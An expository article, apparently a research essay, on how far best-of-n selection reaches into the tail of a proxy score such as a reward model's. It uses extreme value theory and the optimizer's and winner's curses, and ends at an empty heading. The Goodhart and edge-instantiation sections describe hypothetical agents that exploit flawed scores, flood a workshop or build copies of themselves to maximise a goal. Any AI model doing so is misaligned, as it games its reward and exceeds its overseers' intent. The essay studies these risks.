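# How far limited search reaches into the tails of a proxy score

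## Proxy scores, limited search and the objection at issue

A proxy score is a number used to rank options when the quality that matters is too difficult or expensive to measure directly. For example, universities admit students on exam marks, and AI developers train one model to score the outputs of another. A proxy score matches the real goal for many options but not all, so the highest score in a large field tends to reflect some error as well as quality. The amount of error depends on the number of options and on how the scores and their errors are distributed.

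The subject matters in AI safety because of an argument that if a very powerful optimizer is given a slightly wrong goal, the option that scores best by that goal will be something nobody wanted. One reply is that real systems evaluate far too few options to find that one.

### Hiring by test, answering by reward model

A firm has one post to fill and n applicants. It gives each of them a test and hires the top scorer. The applicants are the candidates, and the firm can regard them as random draws from the pool of people who might answer such an advertisement. The distribution of people in that pool, before the firm has selected anyone, is the base distribution. Each candidate has a test result, the proxy score U, and a true value V, which is how well that person would do the job. The error X is whatever separates the two:

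U = V + X

Suppose the firm could put job performance and test scores on the same scale. Ann would perform at 70, but she has a headache and scores 66. Ben would perform at 60, but he has practised on old papers and scores 74. The firm hires Ben, whose error (his score minus his job performance) is +14.

The equation requires no assumptions, because X is defined as the score minus the value. Thomas and Kwa (2023) use the same decomposition in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* and point out that a score which tracks some multiple of the value needs only rescaling to fit it. Claims about how the error behaves are assumptions, above all the claim that X is independent of V. Thomas and Kwa call independence a strong assumption and say that it is violated in real life. They also grant that the world may just contain pairs of scores and values, in which case it could be unnatural to treat the error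 as a separate quantity.

In the AI version of the firm, a language model writes n answers to a question, a second model scores each one, and the system returns the answer with the highest score. The second model is called a reward model, and developers usually train it to predict which answers people prefer. According to OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, they use one because humans have to check carefully whether an answer is helpful or factually accurate, and a model that predicts their verdicts is cheaper. The base distribution here is the language model's distribution over answers to that question.

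This kind of selection works, at least on a small scale. In WebGPT, a GPT-3-era system that browsed the web to answer questions, OpenAI found that keeping the best of 64 answers beat a version trained by reinforcement learning. Part of the gain may have come from the fact that 64 attempts could visit more websites. Keeping the best of only four already made people significantly more likely to prefer the system's answers.

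The size of the error depends on what we choose to count as V. OpenAI's analysis takes human preference as the true objective, but adds that even human preferences can fail to measure what people care about. An answer that flatters the reader has a small error if V is the reader's approval and a large one if V is accuracy. Some error remains under any definition, and *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) starts from the observation that a reward learned from data always has some error.

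### The best of n and the 1-in-n level

The tail function of the score is P(U > x), the probability that a single candidate from the base distribution scores above x. It falls towards zero as x rises. A quantile carries the same information in the other direction: the quantile at p is the score that a fraction p of draws do not exceed, so that the median is the quantile at one half. The quantile at 1 − 1/n is the 1-in-n level, written u_n, and it satisfies

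P(U > u_n) = 1/n

If test scores follow a normal distribution with mean 60 and standard deviation 10, the 1-in-100 level is about 83.

Best-of-n means drawing n candidates independently from the base distribution and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. Its score is the maximum M_n of the n draws. The maximum stays at or below x only if every single draw does, which gives

P(M_n ≤ x) = (1 − P(U > x))^n

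At x = u_n the right-hand side is (1 − 1/n)^n, which is close to 0.37 for all but the smallest n. The best of n therefore beats the 1-in-n level about 63% of the time. Its rank is also seldom far from that level. With n = 100, the best score falls short of the 1-in-20 level in about 0.6% of searches, passes the 1-in-1,000 level in about 9.5%, and passes the one-in-a-million level in about 1 in 10,000.

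These percentages are the same for every continuous distribution of scores, so how far up the ranking an independent search gets depends only on n. The score at that rank also depends on the shape of the distribution's tail. For example, exam marks stop at 100, while the sales of a new novel have no such ceiling.

### Goodhart's law and edge instantiation

Trouble with proxies is usually called Goodhart's law, which comes from economics: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This is a useful warning, but it contains no quantities, so a reader cannot tell from it whether a measure fails after ten candidates or ten billion, or whether it fails completely or only loses some accuracy.

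In *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, Drake Thomas writes that he first took Goodhart's law to mean that optimizing any imperfect proxy hard enough will miss the goal. He then came across a counterexample in which score and true value are jointly normal and positively correlated, so the expected true value rises linearly with the score, however high the score goes. Selecting on the proxy wastes some effort, but selecting harder still raises the expected true value. Thomas and Kwa argue that the outcome depends on the distribution of the error, and that heavy-tailed errors, whose extreme values are comparatively common, are the dangerous case.

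Edge instantiation is a more specific worry about the highest-scoring option. Eliezer Yudkowsky hypothesizes that for most goals people might write down or teach, this option lies at an extreme edge of the space of solutions. The people who set the goal would see it as a weird instance of what they asked for, or as no instance at all. The original statement is Arbital's *Edge instantiation*, a page Yudkowsky last edited in March 2016. Arbital was a website where Yudkowsky, Nate Soares, Paul Christiano and others explained ideas from AI alignment and mathematics between about 2015 and 2017, according to *Eliezer’s Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence*.

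His first example goes back to Bill Hibbard's proposal to give AIs the goal of making humans smile, with pictures of smiling people as training material. Yudkowsky replied that such a system would fill the reachable universe with molecular smiley faces. Smaller smiles leave room for more of them, so the plan with the most smiles is the one with the smallest smiles. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has observed more generally that maximizing some features of a solution tends to push every unconstrained feature to an extreme value. On this account, the search for the maximum systematically leads towards extreme solutions, so the bad result is more than an unlucky reading of an ambiguous instruction.

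In the second example, the sorcerer's apprentice, each patch rules out one extreme plan but leaves another with the highest score. Someone tells an artificial agent to fill a cauldron, and it floods the workshop because its score rises with the amount of water. The owner forbids it to move more than 50 kilograms of material, so it uses its 50 kilograms to build other agents, which flood the workshop. The owner then changes the score to 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise, so that extra water doesn't raise it. But an agent that maximizes the expected score can still raise the probability of success from 99.9% to 99.99% by having copies of itself refill the cauldron over and over, so it ranks that plan above simply filling the cauldron.

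These thought experiments rest on two premises that Yudkowsky names: the highest-scoring option is not automatically what people meant, and human values are too complex for anyone to write out in full as a score. If both hold, the argument shows something about where the maximum of U lies over the whole space of solutions. It doesn't include a base distribution, so it can't be used to estimate how likely a search of a given size is to come near that maximum.

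Yudkowsky concedes part of this. He writes that the problem is "much less severe for nonadvanced agents than advanced agents", and he expects that an agent might choose ordinary-looking solutions while its options are few and turn to extreme ones when it can search more widely. He lists limited optimizers, systems built to invent only solutions that people would find unremarkable, as one possible way out, but he doubts that anyone knows how to build them. Flooding the room would satisfy even a seemingly moderate system that accepts any plan with an expected score of at least 0.999. If the component that suggests plans happens to be minimizing its use of disk space, it could suggest flooding. One strongly maximizing step anywhere in the process may be enough to produce an extreme plan, which is why he calls limited optimization an open problem.

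### The bounded-search objection

The objection depends on the missing base distribution. Any real AI system has finite time and computing power, so it compares ten options, or a hundred, or perhaps a million, and then acts. The solutions warned about in the argument are strange by its own description, and strange solutions are presumably rare among the options a system would ordinarily come up with. A proof about a system that compares all possible options therefore need not apply to one that compares a hundred.

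Thomas and Kwa imagine drawing a document at random from all strings of 10,000 bits and keeping it only if humans rate it highly. There are 2^10,000 such strings, a number with 3,011 digits. One of them may well be a text so manipulative that any human rater would give it full marks, but a hundred random draws will not find it. Similarly, a manager who compares three plans does not end up with the plan that is best at manipulating managers. OpenAI considers best-of-n suitable only for a small amount of optimization, because its measure of how far selection has moved the outputs from the base distribution grows only with the logarithm of n.

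The objection has a compact form. Call a candidate with a high proxy score and low true value an exploit, and let p be the probability that a single draw from the base distribution is one. The chance that n independent draws contain at least one exploit is

1 − (1 − p)^n

which is never more than n times p. In the firm's case an exploit could be an applicant who has bought a stolen answer key. If one person in a million in the pool has done so, a field of 100 applicants contains a cheat about once in 10,000 rounds of hiring, and the firm can reasonably ignore the possibility. If one in fifty has, the field contains a cheat 87% of the time, and a cheat with full marks will probably get the job. The number of applicants is the same in both cases. Counting all the people who could conceivably apply would not have told the firm which case it was in, and the 3,011 digits are equally beside the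 point unless the system really does draw its documents uniformly at random.

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who writes as TurnTrout, raises something close to the objection in the discussion beneath his essay *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*. He reports that he considers at most three plans in most planning sessions. He grants that a planner might stumble on a plan that fools its own evaluation, and asks how large that risk is, quantitatively. His main argument is instead that an agent which cares about an outcome will avoid plans that would trick its judgement, whereas an agent which cares about the grade will look for them. He also warns against treating reflective planning as a cut-down version of exhaustive search.

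Wei Dai, a commenter in the same discussion, answered that people search only a little and still talk themselves into cults and crazy ideologies often enough to matter to whole societies. He concluded that the density of dangerous ideas must be high, and added that an AI as competent as a human society might have to search as much as one does. TurnTrout accepted that the example raised his estimate of the density, but neither of them gave a figure. In the notation above, they were disagreeing about p and n. If the draws are independent, whether the objection holds depends on the same two quantities.

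A small n is therefore only part of a case for safety. The case also depends on how high a proxy score a limited search reaches, and on whether the candidates it finds there are better or just have larger errors in their scores.

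## How far the best of n candidates gets under bounded, light and heavy tails

Extreme value theory is the branch of probability that deals with the largest or smallest of many random draws. For best-of-n, it converts the winner's rank into a score.

### From rank to score

Write F(x) for the probability that one candidate scores at most x, which is one minus the tail function. The formula for the maximum then becomes

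P(M_n ≤ x) = F(x)^n

To see how closely the maximum keeps to the 1-in-n level, suppose a single draw exceeds x with probability c/n, where c is a fixed positive number. The probability that none of the n draws exceeds x is then (1 − c/n)^n, which approaches e^(−c) as n grows. This limit is the previous section's 37% when c = 1, about 5% when c = 3, and about 95% when c = 0.051. So in nine searches out of ten, the best of a million candidates falls between the 1-in-330,000 and 1-in-19.5-million levels.

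If one million scores are drawn independently from the standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), the highest has a 90% chance of falling between 4.53 and 5.32. For exponential scores with mean 1, whose tail function is e^(−x), the same range is 12.7 to 16.8. For a Pareto distribution with index 2 and minimum 1, whose tail function is x^(−2), it is about 580 to 4,400. Repeating the search would probably give nearly the same top score if scores are normal, but could give one several times higher or lower if they are Pareto.

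### Exact definitions of the tails

A reviewer for the Mathematical Association of America noted that common usage of "heavy-tailed" is fuzzy, in a review of Foss, Korshunov and Zachary's textbook *An Introduction to Heavy-Tailed and Subexponential Distributions*. The results below need exact definitions.

A score is bounded if some finite number is a ceiling that it never exceeds. Exam marks are bounded.

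For the unbounded cases, Hazra (2011), in *Essays on regular variations in classical and free setup*, uses the average of e^(λU), where λ is a positive number. A distribution is light-tailed if this average is finite for at least one λ. Equivalently, the tail function stays below some multiple of some decaying exponential. The normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed. (Bounded scores pass the same test trivially, so it is convenient to keep "light-tailed" for scores without a ceiling.)

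The distribution of U is heavy-tailed if the average of e^(λU) is infinite for every positive λ. Equivalently, for every positive λ, e^(λx) · P(U > x) exceeds any given bound at arbitrarily large x. It need not stay above the bound, so a heavy tail may fall steeply over some stretches. The Pareto distribution and the lognormal (the distribution of e^Z when Z is normal) are both heavy-tailed.

Subexponential distributions are a slightly smaller class. Take n independent draws from a distribution of non-negative scores and add them up. The distribution is subexponential if, for every n from 2 upwards,

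P(U_1 + … + U_n > x) / (n · P(U > x)) → 1 as x → ∞

For large x, the probability that the largest of the n draws exceeds x is also close to n · P(U > x), so a very large sum is almost always due to one very large draw. With two exponential draws, by contrast, a large sum usually comes from both being fairly large. If each has mean 1, their sum exceeds x with probability (1 + x)e^(−x), which is 11 times the single-draw probability at x = 10 and 21 times at x = 20. For a subexponential distribution, the ratio would be close to 2. This difference will matter for proxy scores because each is a sum of value and error.

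Every subexponential distribution is heavy-tailed, a result Hazra credits to Čistjakov (1964). Not every heavy-tailed distribution is subexponential, but the familiar ones are, and Foss and colleagues include the Pareto, the lognormal and certain Weibull distributions. When scores can be negative, Hazra replaces every negative score with zero before applying the definition.

### What a hundred, a million and a billion candidates reach

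The 1-in-n level, the x at which P(U > x) = 1/n, is ln n for the exponential distribution and n^(1/a) for a Pareto distribution with tail x^(−a).

| Distribution of scores | Kind of tail | n = 100 | n = 1 million | n = 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on [0, 1] | bounded | 0.99 | 0.999999 | 0.999999999 |
| Standard normal | light | 2.33 | 4.75 | 6.00 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | light | 4.6 | 13.8 | 20.7 |
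| Standard lognormal | heavy | 10 | 116 | 402 |
| Pareto, index 2, minimum 1 | heavy | 10 | 1,000 | 31,600 |

In the bounded-search objection, a small search stops far short of where a huge one would. This is true for Pareto scores, where a search of 100 candidates gets 1% as far as a search of a million. For normal scores it gets almost half as far, so a small search can come close to a large one in score even though its winner is only one in a hundred rather than one in a million.

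The lognormal and Pareto rows agree to within 3% at n = 100 but differ by a factor of nearly 80 at n = 1 billion. Results from small searches are therefore a poor guide to whether a tail is lognormal or Pareto.

All five rows could also describe the same candidates measured on different scales. If E is an exponential score with mean 1, then 1 − e^(−E) is uniform on [0, 1] and e^(E/2) is Pareto with index 2. Similar conversions produce the normal and the lognormal. Each conversion preserves the order of the candidates, so the same candidate wins on every scale, and replacing a heavy-tailed score with its logarithm does not improve the choice. The shape of the tail matters when the score has the same units as the true value, as in U = V + X. If a chooser values a million pounds of sales a thousand times as much as a thousand pounds, switching to the logarithm of sales changes what counts as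 a large error.

### The price of going twice as far

To double the level reached with n candidates, a search needs n² candidates if scores are exponential, because 2 ln n = ln(n²). If scores are Pareto with index a, it needs 2^a · n candidates, which is 4n when a = 2.

The normal distribution has no such simple formula, but *On the norming constants for normal maxima* (Gasull, Jolis and Utzet, 2013) proves that the square of the normal's 1-in-n level always lies between 2 ln n − ln(4π ln n) and 2 ln n. The level is therefore roughly √(2 ln n) when n is very large. Doubling it requires a fourfold increase in ln n, which means about n^4 candidates instead of n.

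| Distribution of scores | Candidates needed to double the level | Starting from 100 | Starting from 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | about n^4 for very large n | 610,000 | 10^21 |
| Exponential | n² | 10,000 | 10^12 |
| Standard lognormal | n times a slowly growing factor | 790 | 39 million |
| Pareto, index 2 | 4n | 400 | 4 million |

The n^4 rule overstates the number of candidates needed for doubling at ordinary sizes. For a search that starts from 100 candidates, the rule gives 100 million, but the exact figure is 610,000, which is closer to n^2.9. For a search that starts from a million, the exponent is about 3.5, so doubling takes about 10^21 candidates. That is still impractical, because a machine that scored a billion candidates per second would need more than 30,000 years.

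Distances are measured from zero on each scale, which is the mean for the standard normal. For a uniform score with a ceiling of 1, adding candidates cannot double a best score of 0.99. We can instead measure the gap between the best score and the ceiling, which halves when the number of candidates doubles.

These candidate counts support a version of the bounded-search objection for light tails. Once a system with normally distributed scores has compared a million independent candidates, no realistic amount of further sampling raises its best score much. For Pareto scores, each fourfold increase in computing power lets the search reach scores twice as high. But the number of candidates needed still grows as a power of the score, so scores near an astronomically distant maximum remain out of reach.

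### The three possible limits

A 1-in-n level is a single number for the winner's typical score. For large n the whole distribution of that score usually settles into one of three shapes. Suppose there are constants a_n > 0 and b_n such that the rescaled maximum, (M_n − b_n)/a_n, has a limiting distribution that is not concentrated on a single point. By the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, which Fisher and Tippett sketched in 1928 and Gnedenko proved rigorously in 1943, the limit must be one of these three distributions, up to a change of origin and scale:

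- Weibull: exp(−(−x)^a) for x < 0, and 1 for x ≥ 0
- Gumbel: exp(−e^(−x)) for every x
- Fréchet: exp(−x^(−a)) for x > 0, and 0 for x ≤ 0

The number a is positive and comes from the tail of the original distribution. Three rows of the table provide examples, and each limit takes one line to derive from F(x)^n:

- Uniform: P(n(M_n − 1) ≤ −y) = (1 − y/n)^n → e^(−y), for y > 0, a Weibull limit with a = 1
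- Exponential: P(M_n − ln n ≤ x) = (1 − e^(−x)/n)^n → exp(−e^(−x)), the Gumbel limit
- Pareto: P(M_n/√n ≤ x) = (1 − x^(−2)/n)^n → exp(−x^(−2)), for x > 0, a Fréchet limit with a = 2

The rescaling shows how predictable the best candidate's score is. For uniform scores, its distance from the ceiling shrinks in proportion to 1/n. For exponential scores, the best score varies by the same amount however large n becomes, while for Pareto scores, it varies in proportion to its typical size.

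Bingham and Ostaszewski (2020), in *Extremes and regular variation*, give the conditions for each limit. The Fréchet limit requires a tail that behaves like a power, so that P(U > tx)/P(U > t) approaches x^(−a) as t grows. Doubling an already high score then divides its tail probability by about 2^a. The Weibull limit requires a finite ceiling, and the probability of a score within a small distance d of that ceiling must behave like d^a. The Gumbel limit requires a positive function s(t) such that P(U > t + x·s(t))/P(U > t) approaches e^(−x) as t rises towards the top of the range. The tail beyond a high score then looks exponential when measured in units of s(t). One suitable choice of s(t) is the mean excess, the average amount by which scores above t exceed t.

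The theorem does not guarantee that a limit exists. Suppose a candidate's score is the number of heads before the first tail in a series of coin tosses. Scores are whole numbers, and each extra head halves the probability. As n grows, the maximum keeps moving in whole-point steps, so no choice of constants makes its distribution converge to a limit of the kind the theorem describes.

Under the same conditions, the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem describes all candidates above a high threshold t, not only the winner. As t rises, the excess over t, divided by a suitable scale, has a tail function that approaches (1 + γx)^(−1/γ), that of the generalized Pareto distribution. The number γ equals 1/a in the Fréchet case, is negative in the Weibull case, and is zero in the Gumbel case, where the formula becomes e^(−x). Among candidates above the 1-in-a-million level, the average excess is about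 0.2 for normal scores, 1 for exponential scores, 28 for lognormal scores and 1,000 for Pareto scores. Statisticians also use the theorem to estimate the shape of a tail from data, because a sample can contain many scores above a threshold but only one maximum.

### Heavy-tailed does not mean Fréchet

A heavy tail does not always give the Fréchet limit. The standard lognormal is subexponential, and therefore heavy-tailed, but *Gumbel and Fréchet convergence of the maxima of independent random walks* (2019) records that its maximum has the Gumbel limit. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) applies the theorem to reward models and matches Weibull with bounded tails, Gumbel with light tails and Fréchet with heavy tails. This shorthand is right for the paper's example of a heavy tail, the Pareto distribution, but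 wrong for the lognormal.

A tail can fall more slowly than every exponential and still fall faster than every power, as the lognormal tail does. Bingham and Ostaszewski note that all unbounded tails with the Gumbel limit fall faster than any power. The lognormal's mean excess keeps growing, but it shrinks as a proportion of the level, from 49% at the 1-in-100 level to 24% at one in a million and 19% at one in a billion. For the Pareto with index 2, the proportion is 100% at every level.

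According to *How fast extinction occurs in bisexual populations with size-depending mating dynamics?* (2025), which uses the theorem to study population growth, Fréchet limits come only from heavy tails and Weibull limits only from bounded distributions, while the Gumbel limit covers some heavy and some light tails. A bounded score can also have a Gumbel limit. For example, a score between 0 and 1 with the tail function exp(1 − 1/(1 − x)) has a 1-in-n level of 1 − 1/(1 + ln n). The best score therefore approaches the ceiling of 1 very slowly, and is typically about 0.93 among a million candidates and about 0.95 among a billion.

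The name "Weibull" can be confusing here, because the ordinary Weibull distribution of engineering statistics has no ceiling. With the tail function exp(−√x), it is subexponential, by a test that Hazra works through, and its maximum has the Gumbel limit. Its 1-in-n level is (ln n)², or about 191 for a million candidates, and doubling that level takes about n^1.41 candidates. This is more than a Pareto tail requires and fewer than an exponential tail requires, so knowing only that a tail is heavy isn't enough to tell how many candidates the next doubling will take.

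### Slow convergence and tails that change character

For normal scores, the Gumbel limit is only a rough approximation at any realistic n. *Tauberian Korevaar* (2022) reports that Fisher and Tippett remarked that the normal maximum approaches this limit "with extreme slowness" and studied a "penultimate" approximation that is better for numerical work. Peter Hall proved in 1979 that, with well-chosen constants a_n and b_n, the largest gap between the two distribution functions shrinks in proportion to 1/ln n, and that no other choice of constants gives a faster rate.

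Gasull and colleagues obtained smaller gaps by setting b_n to the exact 1-in-n level. They calculated a largest gap of about 0.015 for n = 1,000 and 0.005 for n = 10 billion, so ten million times as many candidates reduce the gap by a factor of only three. The gap is larger with the explicit constants usually found in textbooks, and Lei, Ma and Tian (2025) show in *Revisit on the convergence rate of normal extremes* that it then shrinks only in proportion to (ln ln n)²/ln n.

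This doesn't affect the growth table, which comes from solving the tail equation directly, but it matters to anyone who uses √(2 ln n) as a shortcut for the normal level. The shortcut gives 3.03 instead of 2.33 at n = 100, and 5.26 instead of 4.75 at n = 1,000,000.

An error of this size can badly misplace the point at which a search goes wrong. Yano and colleagues consider questions with checkable answers, where a reward model gives normally distributed scores to correct and incorrect answers alike. If correct answers have the higher mean but incorrect ones have the larger standard deviation, the top scorer is likely to be correct in a small search and incorrect in a very large one. They estimate that the top scores of the two groups draw level when n is near

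exp((difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²))

Suppose correct answers have a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and incorrect answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.25. The formula estimates the best n at about 3,000. The score that exactly 1 in n answers exceeds is the same for both groups when there are about 31,600 answers of each kind, so the estimate is too low by a factor of about ten. Yano and colleagues describe it as a leading-order scale rather than the exact best n.

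A mixture can change from light-tailed to heavy-tailed behavior even more sharply. In one example, 9,999 candidates in 10,000 have standard normal scores, and the remaining one has a score from the Pareto distribution in the table, perhaps because the reward model misscores an unusual format. The 1-in-100 level is 2.33, the same as for a purely normal score, and the 1-in-10,000 level is 3.74 instead of 3.72. But the one-in-a-million level is 10 instead of 4.75, and the one-in-a-billion level is 316 instead of 6.

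This mixture is formally heavy-tailed, with a Fréchet limit. Far enough out, its tail function is a fixed fraction of the Pareto's, and Hazra reports that a distribution is subexponential if its tail is eventually a fixed multiple of a subexponential one. Because the odd candidates are rare, their effect appears only at larger n. A developer who tested the reward model on 10,000 answers would be unlikely to notice the heavy tail. Such a test contains one odd candidate on average, half of all odd candidates score below 1.42, and only about 4% of tests include a score above 5.

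The formal class can also be misleading in the other direction. Any score that a computer stores as an ordinary number has a largest possible value, so it is technically bounded. But if a lognormal score has a ceiling of one million, a single draw reaches it with a probability of about 10^(−43), and any feasible search behaves as if there were no ceiling. The best of n depends on the tail function where its value is close to 1/n, so a developer who has sampled 10,000 answers and wants to predict the result of a search over a million must make an assumption about a part of the tail that the sample hardly reaches.

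## The optimizer's curse and the winner's curse

The tables in the previous section show how high a proxy score a search reaches, but not how much of that score is true value. The optimizer's curse is the tendency of the winning candidate's score to exceed its true value, even when the scoring is unbiased for every candidate. Smith and Winkler (2006) named it in *The Optimizer's Curse*, a paper about decision analysts who estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate.

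### Why the top score disappoints

Smith and Winkler assume that scores are unbiased, meaning that the errors average zero for candidates of any given true value. If Ann would perform at 70 and could take the firm's test many times, her scores would average 70. If the firm hired applicants at random, their scores would therefore be right on average. But the top scorer's score is too high on average, because good luck on the test helps an applicant come first. The expected disappointment is the average amount by which the top scorer's score exceeds their true value.

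The proof takes two steps. Let c be the chosen option, which has the highest score, and let b be the option with the highest true value. They may be the same option. Then

U_c − V_c ≥ U_c − V_b ≥ U_b − V_b

The first inequality holds because V_b is at least as large as V_c, and the second because U_c is at least as large as U_b. The true values alone determine which option is b, so b's error averages zero. The winner's error must therefore average zero or more. Ben-Haim (2019) presents the argument in this form in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. The average is zero only if a truly best option always gets the top score. The proof doesn't require the errors to be normal, independent or equal in size.

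In the simplest case, all options have the same true value and their scores have independent standard normal errors. The winner's expected disappointment is then the average maximum of n standard normal draws. This is 0.85 for three options, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred, in units of the error's standard deviation. (The figure for a hundred is a little above the 1-in-100 level of 2.33, because the maximum's distribution is skewed upwards.)

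Expected disappointment shrinks when the options' true values differ, because the best option is then more likely to be chosen. Suppose three options have true values of −1, 0 and 1, with the same standard normal errors. The best one is chosen 73% of the time, and the expected disappointment falls from 0.85 to 0.54. If the true values are −2, 0 and 2, the best one is chosen 92% of the time and the expected disappointment is 0.21. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), which replaced the values of 0.22 and 0.05 that a simulation error had produced in the original paper.

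Errors that all the options share also reduce the disappointment. Smith and Winkler give the example of several plans for developing one oil field, all valued with the same estimate of how much oil it holds. If that estimate is too high, every plan looks better than it is, but none gains an advantage over the others. In their simplest illustration, two equally good options each have a score that is too high or too low by the same fixed amount, with equal probability. If the errors are independent, at least one score is too high 75% of the time, so the winner is overrated that often. If the errors always match, the winner is equally likely to be overrated or underrated, and the average disappointment is zero.

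### The winner's curse in auctions

The winner's curse is an older idea from auctions. In 1971 Capen, Clapp and Campbell, who worked for the oil company Atlantic Richfield, used it to explain why companies had earned so little from drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico. Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, explains it with a common-value auction, in which the prize is worth the same to every bidder but nobody knows how much. Each company's own experts estimate the value. The estimates may be right on average, but the company with the highest estimate tends to bid the most, so the winner is likely to have overestimated the oil's value. It may then lose money or make a smaller profit than it expected.

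The winner's curse follows the same arithmetic as the optimizer's curse. The textbook chapter *The Winner's Curse and Linkage* calculates that if ten bidders have independent estimates, each equally likely to be too high or too low, the highest is too high 99.9% of the time. But with best-of-n, one chooser sees all the scores and picks among many options, whereas in an auction there can be a single option, and the selection is among bidders who each see only their own estimate. A company's estimates can be right on average over all the tracts it bids for and still be too high on average over the tracts it wins.

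Thaler describes two opposing effects of having more rivals in an auction. A company must bid more aggressively to win, but winning is stronger evidence that it has overestimated the prize, which is a reason to bid less. Capen and his co-authors wrote that a company should feel "ill" after beating 50 others to a tract. In laboratory auctions that Thaler reviews, groups of three to five bidders made about 65% of the profit that theory predicts for rational bidders. Groups of six or seven bid more aggressively and lost an average of $0.88 per auction, when theory predicted a profit of $4.68.

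The winner's curse can occur even when bidders underestimate the prize on average. Bazerman and Samuelson (1983), in *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize*, auctioned jars of coins and other small objects to business students. Each jar was worth $8. According to Thaler, the students' estimates averaged $5.13, but the winning bids averaged $10.01. The estimates varied so much that the highest bidder usually paid too much.

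Evidence from real oil leases is more mixed. In one study that Thaler cites, 62% of 1,223 Gulf leases issued between 1954 and 1969 were dry and only 22% were profitable. A second study used different assumptions about prices and discount rates and concluded that the companies had made money. It still found that 12 of the 18 most active bidders would have earned more by bidding less, so the curse may have reduced their profits without eliminating them.

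Companies can also overcorrect. In *Bidding Science Saved* (AAPG Explorer), Capen says that after one expensive sale, several departments at his company cut their figures without telling each other. The geologists lowered the chance of finding oil, the geophysicists shrank the targets, and the researchers took off another 30% or so. The resulting bids were so low that the company bought nothing.

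Statisticians now often use "winner's curse" for both effects. For example, *False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani et al., 2026) uses the term for what happens when an organization chooses a policy with an estimated model and then predicts the benefits with the same model. That case has no rival bidders, and the mechanism is the one Smith and Winkler described.

### How much of a high score to believe

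The expected disappointment is an average over all searches, but a chooser who has seen a score of t wants to know that candidate's expected true value, E[V | U = t]. If value and error are independent and normal, this expectation has an exact formula.

Let V and X have mean zero and variances var(V) and var(X). Since U = V + X, the variance of U is var(V) + var(X). Define the fraction

k = var(V) / (var(V) + var(X))

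and consider the quantity V − kU. Its covariance with U is var(V) − k(var(V) + var(X)), which is zero. V and U are jointly normal, and for jointly normal quantities zero covariance implies independence. The average of V − kU is therefore zero whatever the score turns out to be, which gives

E[V | U = t] = t · var(V) / (var(V) + var(X))

If the mean of V is m instead of zero, the formula applies to distances from m, and the expected value is m + k(t − m).

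If the true values and the errors each have variance 1, then k is one half. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, and the highest of 100 scores averages 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.5. The winner's expected true value is only half of that, about 1.8, but it is still the best choice available, because every other candidate has a lower score and therefore a lower expected value. A random candidate would be worth 0 on average, and a chooser who could see the true values would get 2.5 on average.

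A larger search increases both the disappointment and the true value of the selected candidate. The highest-scoring of a million candidates has an average score of about 6.9 and an average true value of about 3.4.

The same calculation applies to the firm from the first section. Suppose its test scores have a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, with half of the variance due to error. Ben's score of 74 then implies an expected performance of 67, and Ann's 66 implies 63. Ann would have done the job better, but the firm cannot know that from the test, so Ben is the better choice given the scores.

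In *How much do you believe your results?*, Eric Neyman works through the equal-variance case using a government programme that runs trials of 2,000 health treatments. A treatment that scores 4 has an expected true quality of 2. The halving applies to every trial, including those nobody selects, so picking the best one does not cause it. In a comment on the essay, he separates two meanings of "unbiased". In the first, which Smith and Winkler assume, the measurements of treatments with a given quality average out to that quality. In the second, the true qualities of treatments with a given measurement average out to that measurement, which is what a reader of the results needs. The trials in his example are unbiased only in the first sense.

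### Shrinking the scores, and what that requires

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to convert each score into an estimate that is unbiased in the second sense. The chooser specifies a prior (a distribution for the true values before any scoring) and a distribution for the errors. The chooser then uses Bayes' rule to compute each candidate's expected true value given the scores, and picks the candidate with the highest. In the normal case this means multiplying each score's distance from the mean by k, a step statisticians call shrinkage.

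If the prior and the error distribution are right, the expected disappointment disappears. Each revised estimate equals the average true value given all the scores, and because the choice depends only on those scores, it adds no further information about the errors. The chooser therefore needs no extra correction for comparing a hundred candidates instead of three.

If every score shrinks by the same factor, the ranking doesn't change. It can change when some scores are noisier than others. In Neyman's second example, half of the trials have errors with a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1, and their shrinkage factor k is only 0.1. A noisy score of 10 then implies an expected quality of 1, while a precise score of 4 implies 2.

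The shape of the error's tail matters most when nobody knows which scores are noisy. Neyman keeps the two kinds of trial but hides which is which, so a high score is also evidence that its trial was one of the noisy ones. The expected quality is about 0.64 at a score of 2.6, falls to about 0.52 at a score of 4.5, and then rises again. He then varies the amount of noise from trial to trial with a lognormal distribution, so that no trial has a known limit on its noise. The expected quality now peaks at 0.57, at a score of about 2.8, and keeps falling as the score rises further, so a chooser should prefer a score of 3 to a score of 10.

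The remedy is therefore only as good as the distributions that go into it, and Ben-Haim questions where the chooser is supposed to get them. They are hardest to get for the tail, where data are scarcest. Suppose, for example, that values and errors are both standard normal, except that one candidate in 1,000 has an error with a standard deviation of 10. At a score of 2, the expected value is 1.00 to two decimal places with or without this exception. At a score of 7, the simple formula, which ignores the exception, gives 3.5, but the correct answer is about 0.2.

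The simplest method that doesn't need a prior is to measure the winner again. If the second measurement is unbiased and its error is independent of the first, it gives a fair estimate of the winner's value. A second score from the same reward model would not help if it repeated the first error, the problem Bastani et al. describe. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2019) develops estimates and confidence intervals that account for the selection. Correcting only the winner's estimate does not change which candidate is chosen.

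### Disappointment and harm

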